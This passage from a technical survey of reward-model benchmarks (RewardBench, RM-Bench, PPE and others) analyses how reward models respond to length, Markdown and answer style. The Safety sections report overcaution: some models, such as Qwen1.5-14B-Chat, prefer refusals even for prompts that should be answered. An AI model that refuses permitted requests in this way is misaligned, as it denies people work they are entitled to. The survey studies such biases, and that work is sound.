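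Part of this drop comes from the format, because the correct solution has to win nine comparisons instead of one. If the comparisons were independent, a model that won each one about 87% of the time would score 30% on RewardMATH, so the real gap between the two benchmarks is smaller than the difference between 95% and 30%. The two figures also describe different groups, since the first refers to high scorers and the second to most of the reward models that Kim and colleagues tested. The remaining gap could reflect the loss of a stylistic shortcut, but some of the nine incorrect solutions may also be harder to recognise as wrong. *AceMath* says only that the difference in style may partially explain the high RewardBench scores.

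### Code with a one-token bug

The 984 code pairs cover six programming languages, with 164 pairs each. They come from HumanEvalPack, a dataset that contains a working and a buggy solution to every problem. The two versions often differ by one or two tokens.

These code pairs are the closest RewardBench comes to counterfactual pairs. The two answers differ in correctness, while length, layout and comments stay nearly the same. A reward model that scores well on them must therefore be sensitive to small errors in code. However, the pairs can't reveal a length bias, because a reward model could strongly prefer long programs and still rank every pair correctly when neither program is noticeably longer.

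The Reasoning score combines these code pairs with the mathematics pairs, where the two answers do differ in writer and style. Lambert's group found scores from about 35% to 97% in this section. A model could score 50% by guessing on every pair, or by judging all the code pairs correctly while strongly preferring the wrong kind of mathematical solution. Readers need the separate results for mathematics and code to tell which happened.

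### Answers to the wrong instruction

Chat Hard draws mainly on LLMBar, a set of trick questions that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023 to test language models as judges. Its first subset, Natural, has 100 ordinary pairs from existing benchmarks. The other four are adversarial, and their rejected answers can look good at first sight:

- In Neighbor, the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction from the same data.
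- In GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote a similar instruction, and the rejected answer responds to that one.
- In GPTOut, GPT-4 had the original instruction but also a request to be unhelpful.
- The Manual pairs are individually designed traps.

| | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 100 | 134 | 92 | 47 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.0% | 75.4% | 79.3% | 70.2% | 79.3% |
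| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 71.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 74.0% | 81.3% | 18.5% | 36.2% | 54.3% |

Starling-RM-34B was one of the best open reward models of its time, with a final score of 81.4. It ranked 91.0% of the Natural pairs correctly, but only 31.3% of the 134 Neighbor pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 42% and 58% on those pairs, so chance does not explain the result. Starling gave the rejected answer a higher reward in more than two thirds of the Neighbor pairs. If it had only been unable to detect off-topic answers, it would have scored near 50%, so something about the rejected answers must have raised their rewards.

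We can't tell from the score what that something was. The off-topic answers might be longer, more detailed or more fluent, or their layout might resemble that of good answers in Starling's training data. Each cause would need a different correction, so training Starling to ignore length wouldn't help if the cause was fluency.

Results for other models make a single explanation even less likely. In both Neighbor and GPTInst, the rejected answer responds to an instruction similar to the right one. A reward model that ignored the instruction might be expected to do badly on both, yet StableLM Zephyr 3B scored 81.3% on Neighbor and 18.5% on GPTInst. Its preferences presumably depend on other properties of the answers, which differ between the two subsets because the answers were produced in different ways. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did much better than Starling on Neighbor and much worse on GPTOut. Averages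 hide these differences. Starling's 57.2% on Chat Hard, for example, could also be the score of a reward model that is mediocre on every subset.

The section also has 37 pairs from MT Bench with close ratings, 7 or 8 for the chosen answer and 5 or 6 for the rejected one. Most of these pairs differ in style, such as a short answer against a long one. The researchers kept a label if they could see a reason for it, so a label can reflect a preference for one style. Starling scored 91.9% on these pairs and ArmoRM scored 86.5%, even though ArmoRM was far better on Neighbor.

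### Refusals on both sides

The Safety category comes closest to testing one attribute in both directions. In most of its subsets, the chosen answer is a refusal or otherwise harmless, and the rejected one complies with a dangerous or offensive request. In 250 pairs from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, the prompt only sounds unsafe, such as a question about violence in a fictional story, and the helpful answer is chosen over the refusal.

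| | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest, should refuse | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 100 | 100 | 154 | 136 | 250 |
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 90.4% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 21.0% | 66.2% | 37.5% | 94.8% |

ArmoRM mostly prefers refusals where they are appropriate and helpful answers elsewhere. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat tends to prefer refusals even for prompts that should be answered, while UltraRM tends to prefer compliance even with dangerous requests. An average over the whole section would partly hide these differences. A reward model that always preferred the more cautious answer would rank up to 490 of the 740 pairs (66%) correctly without distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

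This section has an advantage over the others because refusals appear as both preferred and rejected answers, so a fixed preference for refusals raises accuracy on some subsets and lowers it on others. But the answers differ in other ways too. For the dangerous and offensive requests, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and Dolphin, a model without safety training, wrote the harmful answers. The writers vary more in the XSTest pairs. Where no model had refused a harmless prompt, the researchers inserted the stock refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

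That sentence is very short next to a full reply. A reward model that favours long answers would tend to rank such a pair correctly and do badly where a short refusal is the better answer. UltraRM also shows this pattern, which Lambert's group attributes to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Their explanation is plausible, particularly as UltraRM ranked 90.5% of the length-matched chat pairs correctly. Separating the two explanations would require refusals as long as the helpful answers, or the same refusal written at several lengths.

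### Nearly perfect scores

The models that led RewardBench in 2024 are now of historical interest. Even then, scores on some subsets were close to the maximum. FsfairX scored 99.4% on Chat, and by the end of the year scores on the mathematics pairs were also near the maximum. In the later test by Shinoda and colleagues, the most accurate reward model, INF, got fewer than 4% of the pairs wrong, which left few errors to distinguish the best reward models. Malik and colleagues released the harder RewardBench 2 in 2025.

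In 2024, Lambert's group listed as an open question whether a reward model that scores higher on RewardBench produces a better policy. RM-Bench later tested this.

### The same design in law

The pairwise format has spread to instruction following, images, answers based on retrieved documents, and agents. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recently applied it to Chinese legal tasks. About 30 language models answered each type of task, and the researchers scored the answers with fixed rules or with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed criteria written by legal annotators. A chosen answer had to rank in the top half and beat the rejected one by at least 10%. Five law students then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the students agreed with the automatic label.

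This yields 1,331 pairs whose labels are documented more carefully than most in RewardBench. However, strong proprietary models wrote a larger share of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones, and the reverse is true of medium-sized models. The chosen answers are also a third longer on average.

| Type of task | Pairs | Mean length, chosen | Mean length, rejected | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B as judge |
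|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 449.9 | 435.9 | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| Understanding | 228 | 670.5 | 566.9 | 70.6% | 68.9% |
| Analysis | 377 | 661.7 | 446.2 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Decision | 296 | 648.4 | 345.5 | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| Writing | 124 | 995.0 | 874.7 | 72.6% | 70.6% |

The Skywork model, a standard reward model, is most accurate on analysis and decision tasks, where the difference in length is largest. A reward model that favours long answers would benefit most on these tasks. But accuracy follows the same order across the five task types for Qwen3-8B, a prompted judge that is told not to let length influence its verdict. Errors in analysis and decision tasks may be easier to recognise, or the judge may favour length despite the instruction.

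Huang and colleagues did examine one bias, the tendency of a judge to prefer answers it wrote, and found no sign of it. To test whether the benchmark predicts practical use, they also had ten reward models and judges each select the best of four answers to questions from two legal benchmarks. Ranking them by the quality of their selections gave almost the same order as ranking them by LegalRewardBench score, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The test is not fully independent, because one of the two benchmarks, LawBench, also supplied 182 of LegalRewardBench's items. The test would also miss a length bias if longer answers also tend to score higher on those two benchmarks.

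## RM-Bench and its three answer styles

On many RewardBench pairs, a reward model can choose correctly by detecting which language model wrote an answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write both answers to most prompts. It also includes every answer in three styles, so the better answer is plainer than the worse one in some comparisons and more elaborate in others.

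### How the answers came about

The benchmark covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, the researchers took questions from AlpacaEval and removed 286 that do not depend on factual knowledge, which left 519. They asked GPT-4o to write a correct answer to each and then a version with a factual error. Human annotators checked both, and the researchers dropped the question if the first answer was wrong or the second was correct. In one example, the correct answer presents Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one names quantum entanglement instead.

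For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer, so they did not need to introduce errors deliberately. They checked the mathematics against reference solutions and the code with automatic tests. The problems come from MATH and HumanEvalPack, which RewardBench also used, but the pairs no longer contrast human with machine writing because GPT-4o wrote both answers.

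Safety is the only domain where the better and worse answers don't always come from the same model. For 157 prompts that only sound dangerous, GPT-4o wrote both the helpful answer and the refusal that counts as worse, which it was instructed to make overcautious. For 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers. A reward model could still succeed on the harmful prompts by recognising GPT-4o's writing.

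GPT-4o's ordinary answers are detailed and use Markdown, so they serve as the most elaborate style. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that text to make a concise one. The average lengths in tokens are:

| | Chosen: concise | Chosen: detailed | Chosen: with Markdown | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
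| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 | 40 | 406 | 489 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 | 29 | 183 | 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 | 321 | 504 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 | 488 | 623 | 658 |

The paper gives two sizes for the chat set, 183 prompts in the text and 129 in its table of statistics. The published scores fit 183. One chat score of 33.88%, for example, equals 186 out of 549 comparisons (three for each of 183 prompts), but no whole number out of 387 (three for each of 129) gives that percentage. Later papers seem to use the smaller set. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists 129 chat prompts, and *AdaJudge* (2026) gives a total of about 1,330 test items, which also fits 129. Chat scores from the original paper and from later ones may therefore use different prompts. The mathematics count is also odd, because the researchers started with 447 problems and ended with 529 test items.

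### Nine comparisons per prompt

With three versions of each answer, every prompt yields nine comparisons between a chosen and a rejected answer. Liu and colleagues arrange them in a 3 × 3 matrix and average the accuracies in three groups:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
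| **Chosen: with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Easy comparisons the correct answer is the more elaborate one, in Normal comparisons the two answers have the same style, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model that responds to content should score highly on all three, while one that relies on length or Markdown does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The overall figures weight the four domains equally, and the safety figure is the average of its two halves.

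### Two opposite patterns

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average, 70.1%. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model scored through its implicit DPO rewards, averaged 64.8%. Their results by domain, in per cent, are:

| | Skywork: Easy | Skywork: Normal | Skywork: Hard | SOLAR: Easy | SOLAR: Normal | SOLAR: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 |
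| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 44.5 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 56.0 | 50.1 | 42.5 |
| Safety, should respond | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 82.0 | 94.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 46.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| All domains | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork's accuracy falls steeply as style increasingly favors the wrong answer. The researchers stress that its 46.6% accuracy on Hard comparisons is below the 50% expected from guessing, but this figure combines two very different results. Skywork ranked about 93% of the Hard safety comparisons correctly, but only about 31% of those in chat, mathematics and code, where it usually scored the elaborate wrong answer higher.

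SOLAR does better overall when the correct answer is the plainer one, but on code its accuracy rises when the correct answer is more elaborate, as Skywork's does. The overall row therefore doesn't show that SOLAR's response to style depends on the domain.

The training method also matters. The researchers compared standard reward models with DPO models trained on the same four preference datasets, using 60,000 pairs from each:

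| Preference data | Standard model: Easy | Standard model: Hard | DPO model: Easy | DPO model: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 49.7% | 53.6% | 69.6% |
| StackExchange | 86.7% | 23.7% | 79.5% | 37.2% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 45.4% | 86.7% | 25.4% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0% | 15.5% | 82.8% | 29.5% |

When trained on HH-RLHF data, the standard model is more accurate when the correct answer is elaborate, while the DPO model is more accurate when it is plain. When trained on Nectar data, both are more accurate when the correct answer is elaborate, but the gap is 16 points for the standard model and 61 for the DPO model. A skew in the preference data alone therefore doesn't predict how a reward model trained on that data responds to style.

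The DPO models averaged 2 to 5 points more than the standard ones across all comparisons, but their averages fell by 6 to 14 points without the reference model. The reward is then the log-probability of the answer, which drops with every additional token, so short answers have a built-in advantage.

### Direction without size

A simple model shows what the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy can measure. Let $q$ be the content margin, meaning the amount by which the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected answer's when their styles match. Suppose the more elaborate answer in a pair always gets a bonus $s$. The chosen answer then wins an Easy comparison if $q + s > 0$, a Normal one if $q > 0$ and a Hard one if $q - s > 0$. For a positive bonus,

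$$\text{Easy} - \text{Hard} = \text{share of pairs with } -s < q \le s.$$

The gap is positive if the bonus favours elaborate answers and changes enough rankings to affect the accuracy scores. A negative gap suggests a preference for plain answers. The size of the gap depends on the content margins as much as on the bonus. If every margin is 0.5, a bonus of 0.6 and a bonus of 6 both produce 100% accuracy on Easy and 0% on Hard.

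Skywork's gap is 59 points in mathematics and less than 2 points on harmful prompts. Skywork may give style a similar bonus in both domains but score refusals so far above harmful answers that the bonus rarely changes which one wins. Results from another reward model, Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, make this plausible. It rates correctness and verbosity separately, and Liu and colleagues plotted both ratings for concise and detailed answers. The correctness ratings clearly separated chosen from rejected answers only in the safety domain, while the two groups largely overlapped in mathematics and code.

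### A deliberate change with side effects

RM-Bench is much closer to an experiment than RewardBench. The researchers chose the styles, and every answer appears in all of them, so correct answers are no more likely than incorrect ones to use Markdown. The safety items include refusals in short, long and formatted versions, whereas RewardBench's stock refusals did not vary in this way.

Each change of style comes from a single rewrite, though, and the rewrites changed more than style. The concise chat answers are summaries about a tenth as long as the detailed ones, and a reader might reasonably want what they leave out. Removing Markdown also shortened answers, from 385 to 172 tokens for the chosen safety answers and from 720 to 500 in mathematics. Markdown symbols account for only part of the difference. In the Schrödinger example, only the Markdown version describes the apparatus, with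 its Geiger counter and poison.

The error can also differ between versions of the same answer. One coding problem requires rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong solutions use Python's built-in rounding function, which treats halves differently. The detailed versions, unlike the concise one, also contain a false claim that the function meets the requirement. A reward model that marks down a detailed version may be reacting to this extra false statement.

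Answers in the same style can still differ in length. In chat, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351. Even some Normal comparisons therefore put a reward model that favours length at a slight disadvantage and give one that favours brevity a slight advantage. In code, concise correct answers are only about a quarter shorter than those with Markdown, so a small accuracy gap there could simply mean that the styles barely differ.

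GPT-4o rewrote the concise answers twice and the Markdown answers not at all, so traces of rewriting vary with style. Reber and colleagues designed a double rewrite to remove this kind of error.

RM-Bench labels the correct answer as better, so a reward model has to score a correct 40-token answer above a 489-token answer with one factual error. This rule makes sense for a test of factual judgement, but some readers might still find the longer answer more useful. A reward model trained on their preferences would then lose points for predicting them, even if the rewrites were perfect.

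### Comparing an answer with itself

RM-Bench computes its nine accuracies from six rewards per prompt, one for each of the three styles of the correct and incorrect answers. Each accuracy compares correct answers with incorrect ones. The published accuracies don't include comparisons between two versions of the same answer, which would measure style bias more directly.

The same six rewards would allow it. For $n$ prompts, with $k$ standing for the chosen answer ($c$) or the rejected one ($r$), the average effect of expanding a concise answer into a detailed one is

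$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{detail}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{k \in \{c,\,r\}} \Big[ R(x_i, y_{i,k}^{\text{detailed}}) - R(x_i, y_{i,k}^{\text{concise}}) \Big].$$

Comparing the Markdown version with the detailed version in the same way gives the corresponding estimate for Markdown. Averaging chosen and rejected answers separately would show whether detail raises the reward as much when the answer contains an error. Rewards have no common scale, so comparing reward models would also require a reference unit, such as each model's typical content margin.

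In an example from the paper, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat a reward of 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66. This increase of 0.19 is nineteen times the original gap between the correct and wrong answers.

These estimates would include all the side effects of the rewrites, so they would measure the effect of GPT-4o's restyling, not of length or Markdown alone. They would still show how strongly a reward model responds to the restyling, and they would separate the effect of adding detail from that of adding Markdown, which the published Easy and Hard figures average together.

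### Four reward models and their policies

Liu and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench scores predict how trained policies behave. They used four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, trained on the four datasets in the table above, and the policies trained with each using PPO. Training data size, starting model and settings were the same throughout.

For style, RM-Bench compared reward models' Hard accuracy in chat with policies' results on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated evaluation of chat models that can adjust for length and Markdown. Policies trained with higher-scoring reward models depended less on style for their results. A similar check with AlpacaEval used only the matrix cell that pairs concise correct answers with detailed wrong ones. Higher accuracy in that cell also went with policies that did better once the evaluation adjusted for length.

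This trend is based on only four data points. The chat Hard accuracies were 12.6%, 15.9%, 20.2% and 52.8%, so the trend depends heavily on the one reward model that scored far above the rest. That model was trained on HH-RLHF, which differs from the other datasets in more than its treatment of style.

RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 ($p = 0.07$) with performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 ($p = 0.51$) for RewardBench. The paper's abstract describes the RM-Bench correlation as strong, but the section that reports it describes it as moderate and "trending toward significance". The $p$-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably four reward models in three task areas. If the twelve points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap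 too much to show which benchmark predicts performance better, and points that share a reward model are not independent.

The researchers also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They justify the difference by the uniform style of code answers, but choosing the measure separately for each task makes a correlation easier to find. When they used reward models for best-of-N selection on mathematics and coding problems, the models with higher RM-Bench scores produced larger gains. They caution that these correlations may not hold for other starting models or training methods.

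### Skywork-Reward-V2

Hard accuracy rose sharply in July 2025, when *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Human annotators verified a small part with the help of search engines and language models. Language models labelled more pairs by following the human examples, and reward models from earlier training rounds helped filter the rest, leaving about 26 million pairs for training. An experimental version, 40M, also learned from discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

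The table compares three of these models and the experimental version with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model in their tests. All figures are percentages. PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, RMB is another reward-model benchmark, and JudgeBench contains pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct.

| | INF-ORM 70B | V2 Qwen3 0.6B | V2 Qwen3 8B | V2 Llama 3.1 8B | V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M |
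|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, human preferences | 64.2 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 68.3 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| RM-Bench, average | 75.4 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| RM-Bench, Easy | 92.1 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
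| RM-Bench, Normal | 80.0 | 78.0 | 85.7 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 54.0 | 54.8 | 70.1 | 86.5 | 93.5 |

INF-ORM and the Llama-based V2 model have similar accuracies on RewardBench, at 95.1% and 96.4%, but their Hard accuracies on RM-Bench are 32 points apart. Shinoda and colleagues found that INF-ORM was almost equally accurate on RewardBench whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter than the rejected one. On RM-Bench, however, its Easy and Hard accuracies differ by 38 points.

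The V2 models' smaller gaps could come from a weaker response to style, better recognition of errors, or both. Error recognition clearly improved, since normal accuracy, where styles match, rose from 80.0% for INF-ORM to 96.9% for the 40M version. With larger content margins, the same style bonus would overturn fewer rankings.

The Easy and Hard accuracies give a rough estimate of any remaining bonus if we assume that the content margins follow a normal distribution and that the bonus is the same in every pair. The estimated bonus is about 0.66 standard deviations of the margins for INF-ORM, 0.39 for the V2 Llama model and 0.23 for the 40M version. From INF-ORM to the 40M version, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrinks by a factor of nine, but the estimated bonus shrinks only by a factor of about three. Both assumptions are crude, especially with four domains mixed together, but the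 calculation shows how a model can score 93.5% on Hard and still noticeably prefer elaborate answers.

Cleaner data may have weakened the response to style. In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues saw reward models pick up surface patterns such as text format when the training pairs contradicted one another. They left these experiments out of their main results because they had not studied them enough. Data cannot be the whole explanation, since the Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same pairs but their scores on Hard differ by 16 points.

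The researchers tried to keep test questions out of the training data by removing examples that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. A later search for shorter overlaps with both prompts and answers found no further contamination, though such searches can miss paraphrases.

They also trained policies with the new reward models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat evaluations when trained with the V2 Llama reward model, against 34.4 when trained with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The comparison does not include the length or formatting of the policies' answers, so it is unclear whether the answers became more elaborate.

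### What later papers report

*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes the Llama-based V2 model as the leader of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and includes three V2 models in its tests for persistent biases. Such tests are necessary because RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. While building it, Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tülu reward model strongly favoured bare code over code with an explanation, a preference outside the benchmark's scope. Hard accuracy also does not measure how a model responds to flattery or a confident tone, which *BiasReducer* covers with a separate benchmark alongside RM-Bench's Hard comparisons.

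Some recent papers leave out the style comparison. *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) report RM-Bench accuracy for each domain, averaged over Easy, Normal and Hard. Such an average can hide large differences between models. In the original RM-Bench results, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR have almost the same overall score, 64.9% and 64.8%. But BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored 90.7% on Easy and 34.5% on Hard, while SOLAR scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard.

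## Human votes and model ratings as labels in PPE and RMB

On most RM-Bench prompts, the better answer is the one without an error. Many chatbot requests have no single correct answer, so a benchmark that includes them depends on somebody's judgement. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and RMB, both from October 2024, take most of their labels from such judgements. PPE uses votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and RMB uses ratings by GPT-4. PPE also has a separate set of answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so readers can compare how the same reward models do on both kinds of label.

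### Two sets of labels in PPE

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one of them or for a tie. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced PPE, Evan Frick and his co-authors used 16,038 of these comparisons between 20 language models. They sampled the models about equally often. They also removed conversations that a moderation program flagged as harmful, so the votes are a poor test of refusals. The paper reports 6,120 voters for the benchmark, but this may be a copying error, because it reports the same number for a later experiment, where the number fits the other statistics.

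The correctness set has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests, which cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), science (GPQA), Python programming (MBPP-Plus) and instruction following that a program can check (IFEval). For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and the researchers marked them using the test's own checks. They generally dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Both answers come from the same language model, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which model wrote an answer, as it could on many RewardBench pairs.

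The 32 answers also allow a best-of-N test, in which the researchers plot how often the reward model's top choice is correct as N grows from 1 to 32. If the curve rises and then falls, having more answers to choose from has made the reward model more likely to pick a wrong answer that it scored highly.

### Metrics beyond accuracy

PPE's other metrics for the votes treat the reward model as a voter. In each comparison, the answer with the higher reward counts as a win for the language model that wrote it. These wins give a ranking of the 20 language models and a win rate for each of the 190 pairs.

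- The Spearman and Kendall correlations compare this ranking with the one from human votes.
- The row-wise Pearson correlation compares the win rates themselves, one language model at a time.
- Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, whether or not their order is right.
- Confidence agreement rises when the reward model and the voters both clearly separate two models in the same order, and falls when they do so in opposite orders.
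- The Brier score measures how far the reward model's confidence in the order of two models is from the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| | Accuracy | Spearman correlation | Separability | Confidence agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 84.7% | 93.9% | 0.07 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 | 75.3% | 64.4% | 0.22 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.34 | 76.3% | 35.6% | 0.33 |
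| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 69.5% | 87.9% | 0.07 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of all the reward models and judges in the published results, but the highest Spearman correlation of any trained reward model. Averaging over many comparisons can explain this. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 70% of comparisons, and a reward model agrees with individual votes 56% of the time, whichever model the voter preferred. The reward model then prefers A in 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 52.4% of comparisons. Each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so small leads like this can produce a nearly correct ranking.

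Errors caused by a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, do not average out in this way, because some language models usually write longer answers than others. The paper does not define NaiveVerbosityModel, but its name and results suggest a rule that prefers the longer answer. It is three points more accurate than the Skywork model, but its ranking of the 20 models is far worse. Rank correlation can therefore reveal a bias that accuracy misses, unless the voters share that bias to the same degree.

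*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual answers, such as training, and that Spearman correlation may suit ranking models.

### When the voters share the bias

A reward model gains accuracy when it shares a bias in the labels. Suppose that in 60 of 100 votes one answer is clearly better and wins. In the other 40 the two answers are equally good, and voters choose the longer one 28 times. A reward model that judges quality perfectly and ignores length would match 60 + 20 = 80 votes on average. If it also gave a bonus for length, too small to affect the 60 clear cases, it would match 60 + 28 = 88, so removing the bias would lower its accuracy by eight points.

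Length and grammar probably influence these labels. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. These judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. In PPE, NaiveVerbosityModel matched 59.8% of the human votes, a higher share than five trained reward models, including Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron.

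PPE also reports results for votes in which the shorter answer won. The table shows them alongside accuracy on all votes and on the correctness set.

| | All votes | Votes for the shorter answer | Correctness, average | Correctness, MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 69% | 68% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 45.8% | 60% | 44% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 61% | 49% |
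| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 64% | 74% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 6.1% | 46% | 31% |

InternLM2-7B-Reward is three points more accurate than Nemotron on all votes but 17 points less accurate on votes for the shorter answer. This suggests that InternLM2's accuracy depends more on length, or on something correlated with length, than Nemotron's does. InternLM2's low accuracy on votes for the shorter answer would not prove a bias by itself, since those votes may be harder to predict.

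The experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model later scored eleven points higher on PPE's human votes than the best model in the PPE paper. A model can raise this score by judging content better or by matching the voters' taste in style more closely.

### What checked labels leave open

Voters' preferences do not affect the labels in the correctness set, where NaiveVerbosityModel does slightly worse than guessing. Choosing longer answers does even more harm in the best-of-N test. On answers by Llama 3 8B, NaiveVerbosityModel chose correctly 45% of the time at the most favourable N, but only 32% of the time at N = 32. Trained reward models can also get worse as N grows. On answers by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward's share of correct choices fell from 57% at its peak to 46% at N = 32.

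Even when the labels are correct, the two answers can differ in other ways, such as length. On the programming problems, preferring the longer answer gives 31% accuracy, so preferring the shorter one would give up to 69%. Of the reward models and judges in the published table, only OffsetBias did better, with 74%. A reward model that merely preferred shorter code would therefore appear to be skilled at programming. The researchers had asked the language models to add comments explaining each part of the code, because the answers were otherwise nearly identical, and these comments gave the answers more room to differ in length.

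InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44% on these problems, which is consistent with a preference for long answers. The score could also come from poor judgement of code, and the correctness set provides no way to distinguish the two explanations.

### Style control by regression

Votes can still be useful if one can estimate how much style contributed to them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a way to do this for the language models on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. The Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each model $m$ has a strength $\beta_m$. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers as extra variables:

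$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{s} \gamma_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_s = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{s,A} - f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A} + f_{s,B}}\right).$$

Here $f_{s,A}$ is the amount of style feature $s$ in A's answer. The four features are the length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. A logistic regression fits the strengths $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ jointly to all the votes. Dividing by the sum makes each difference relative to the two answers' total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between short answers. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

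| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

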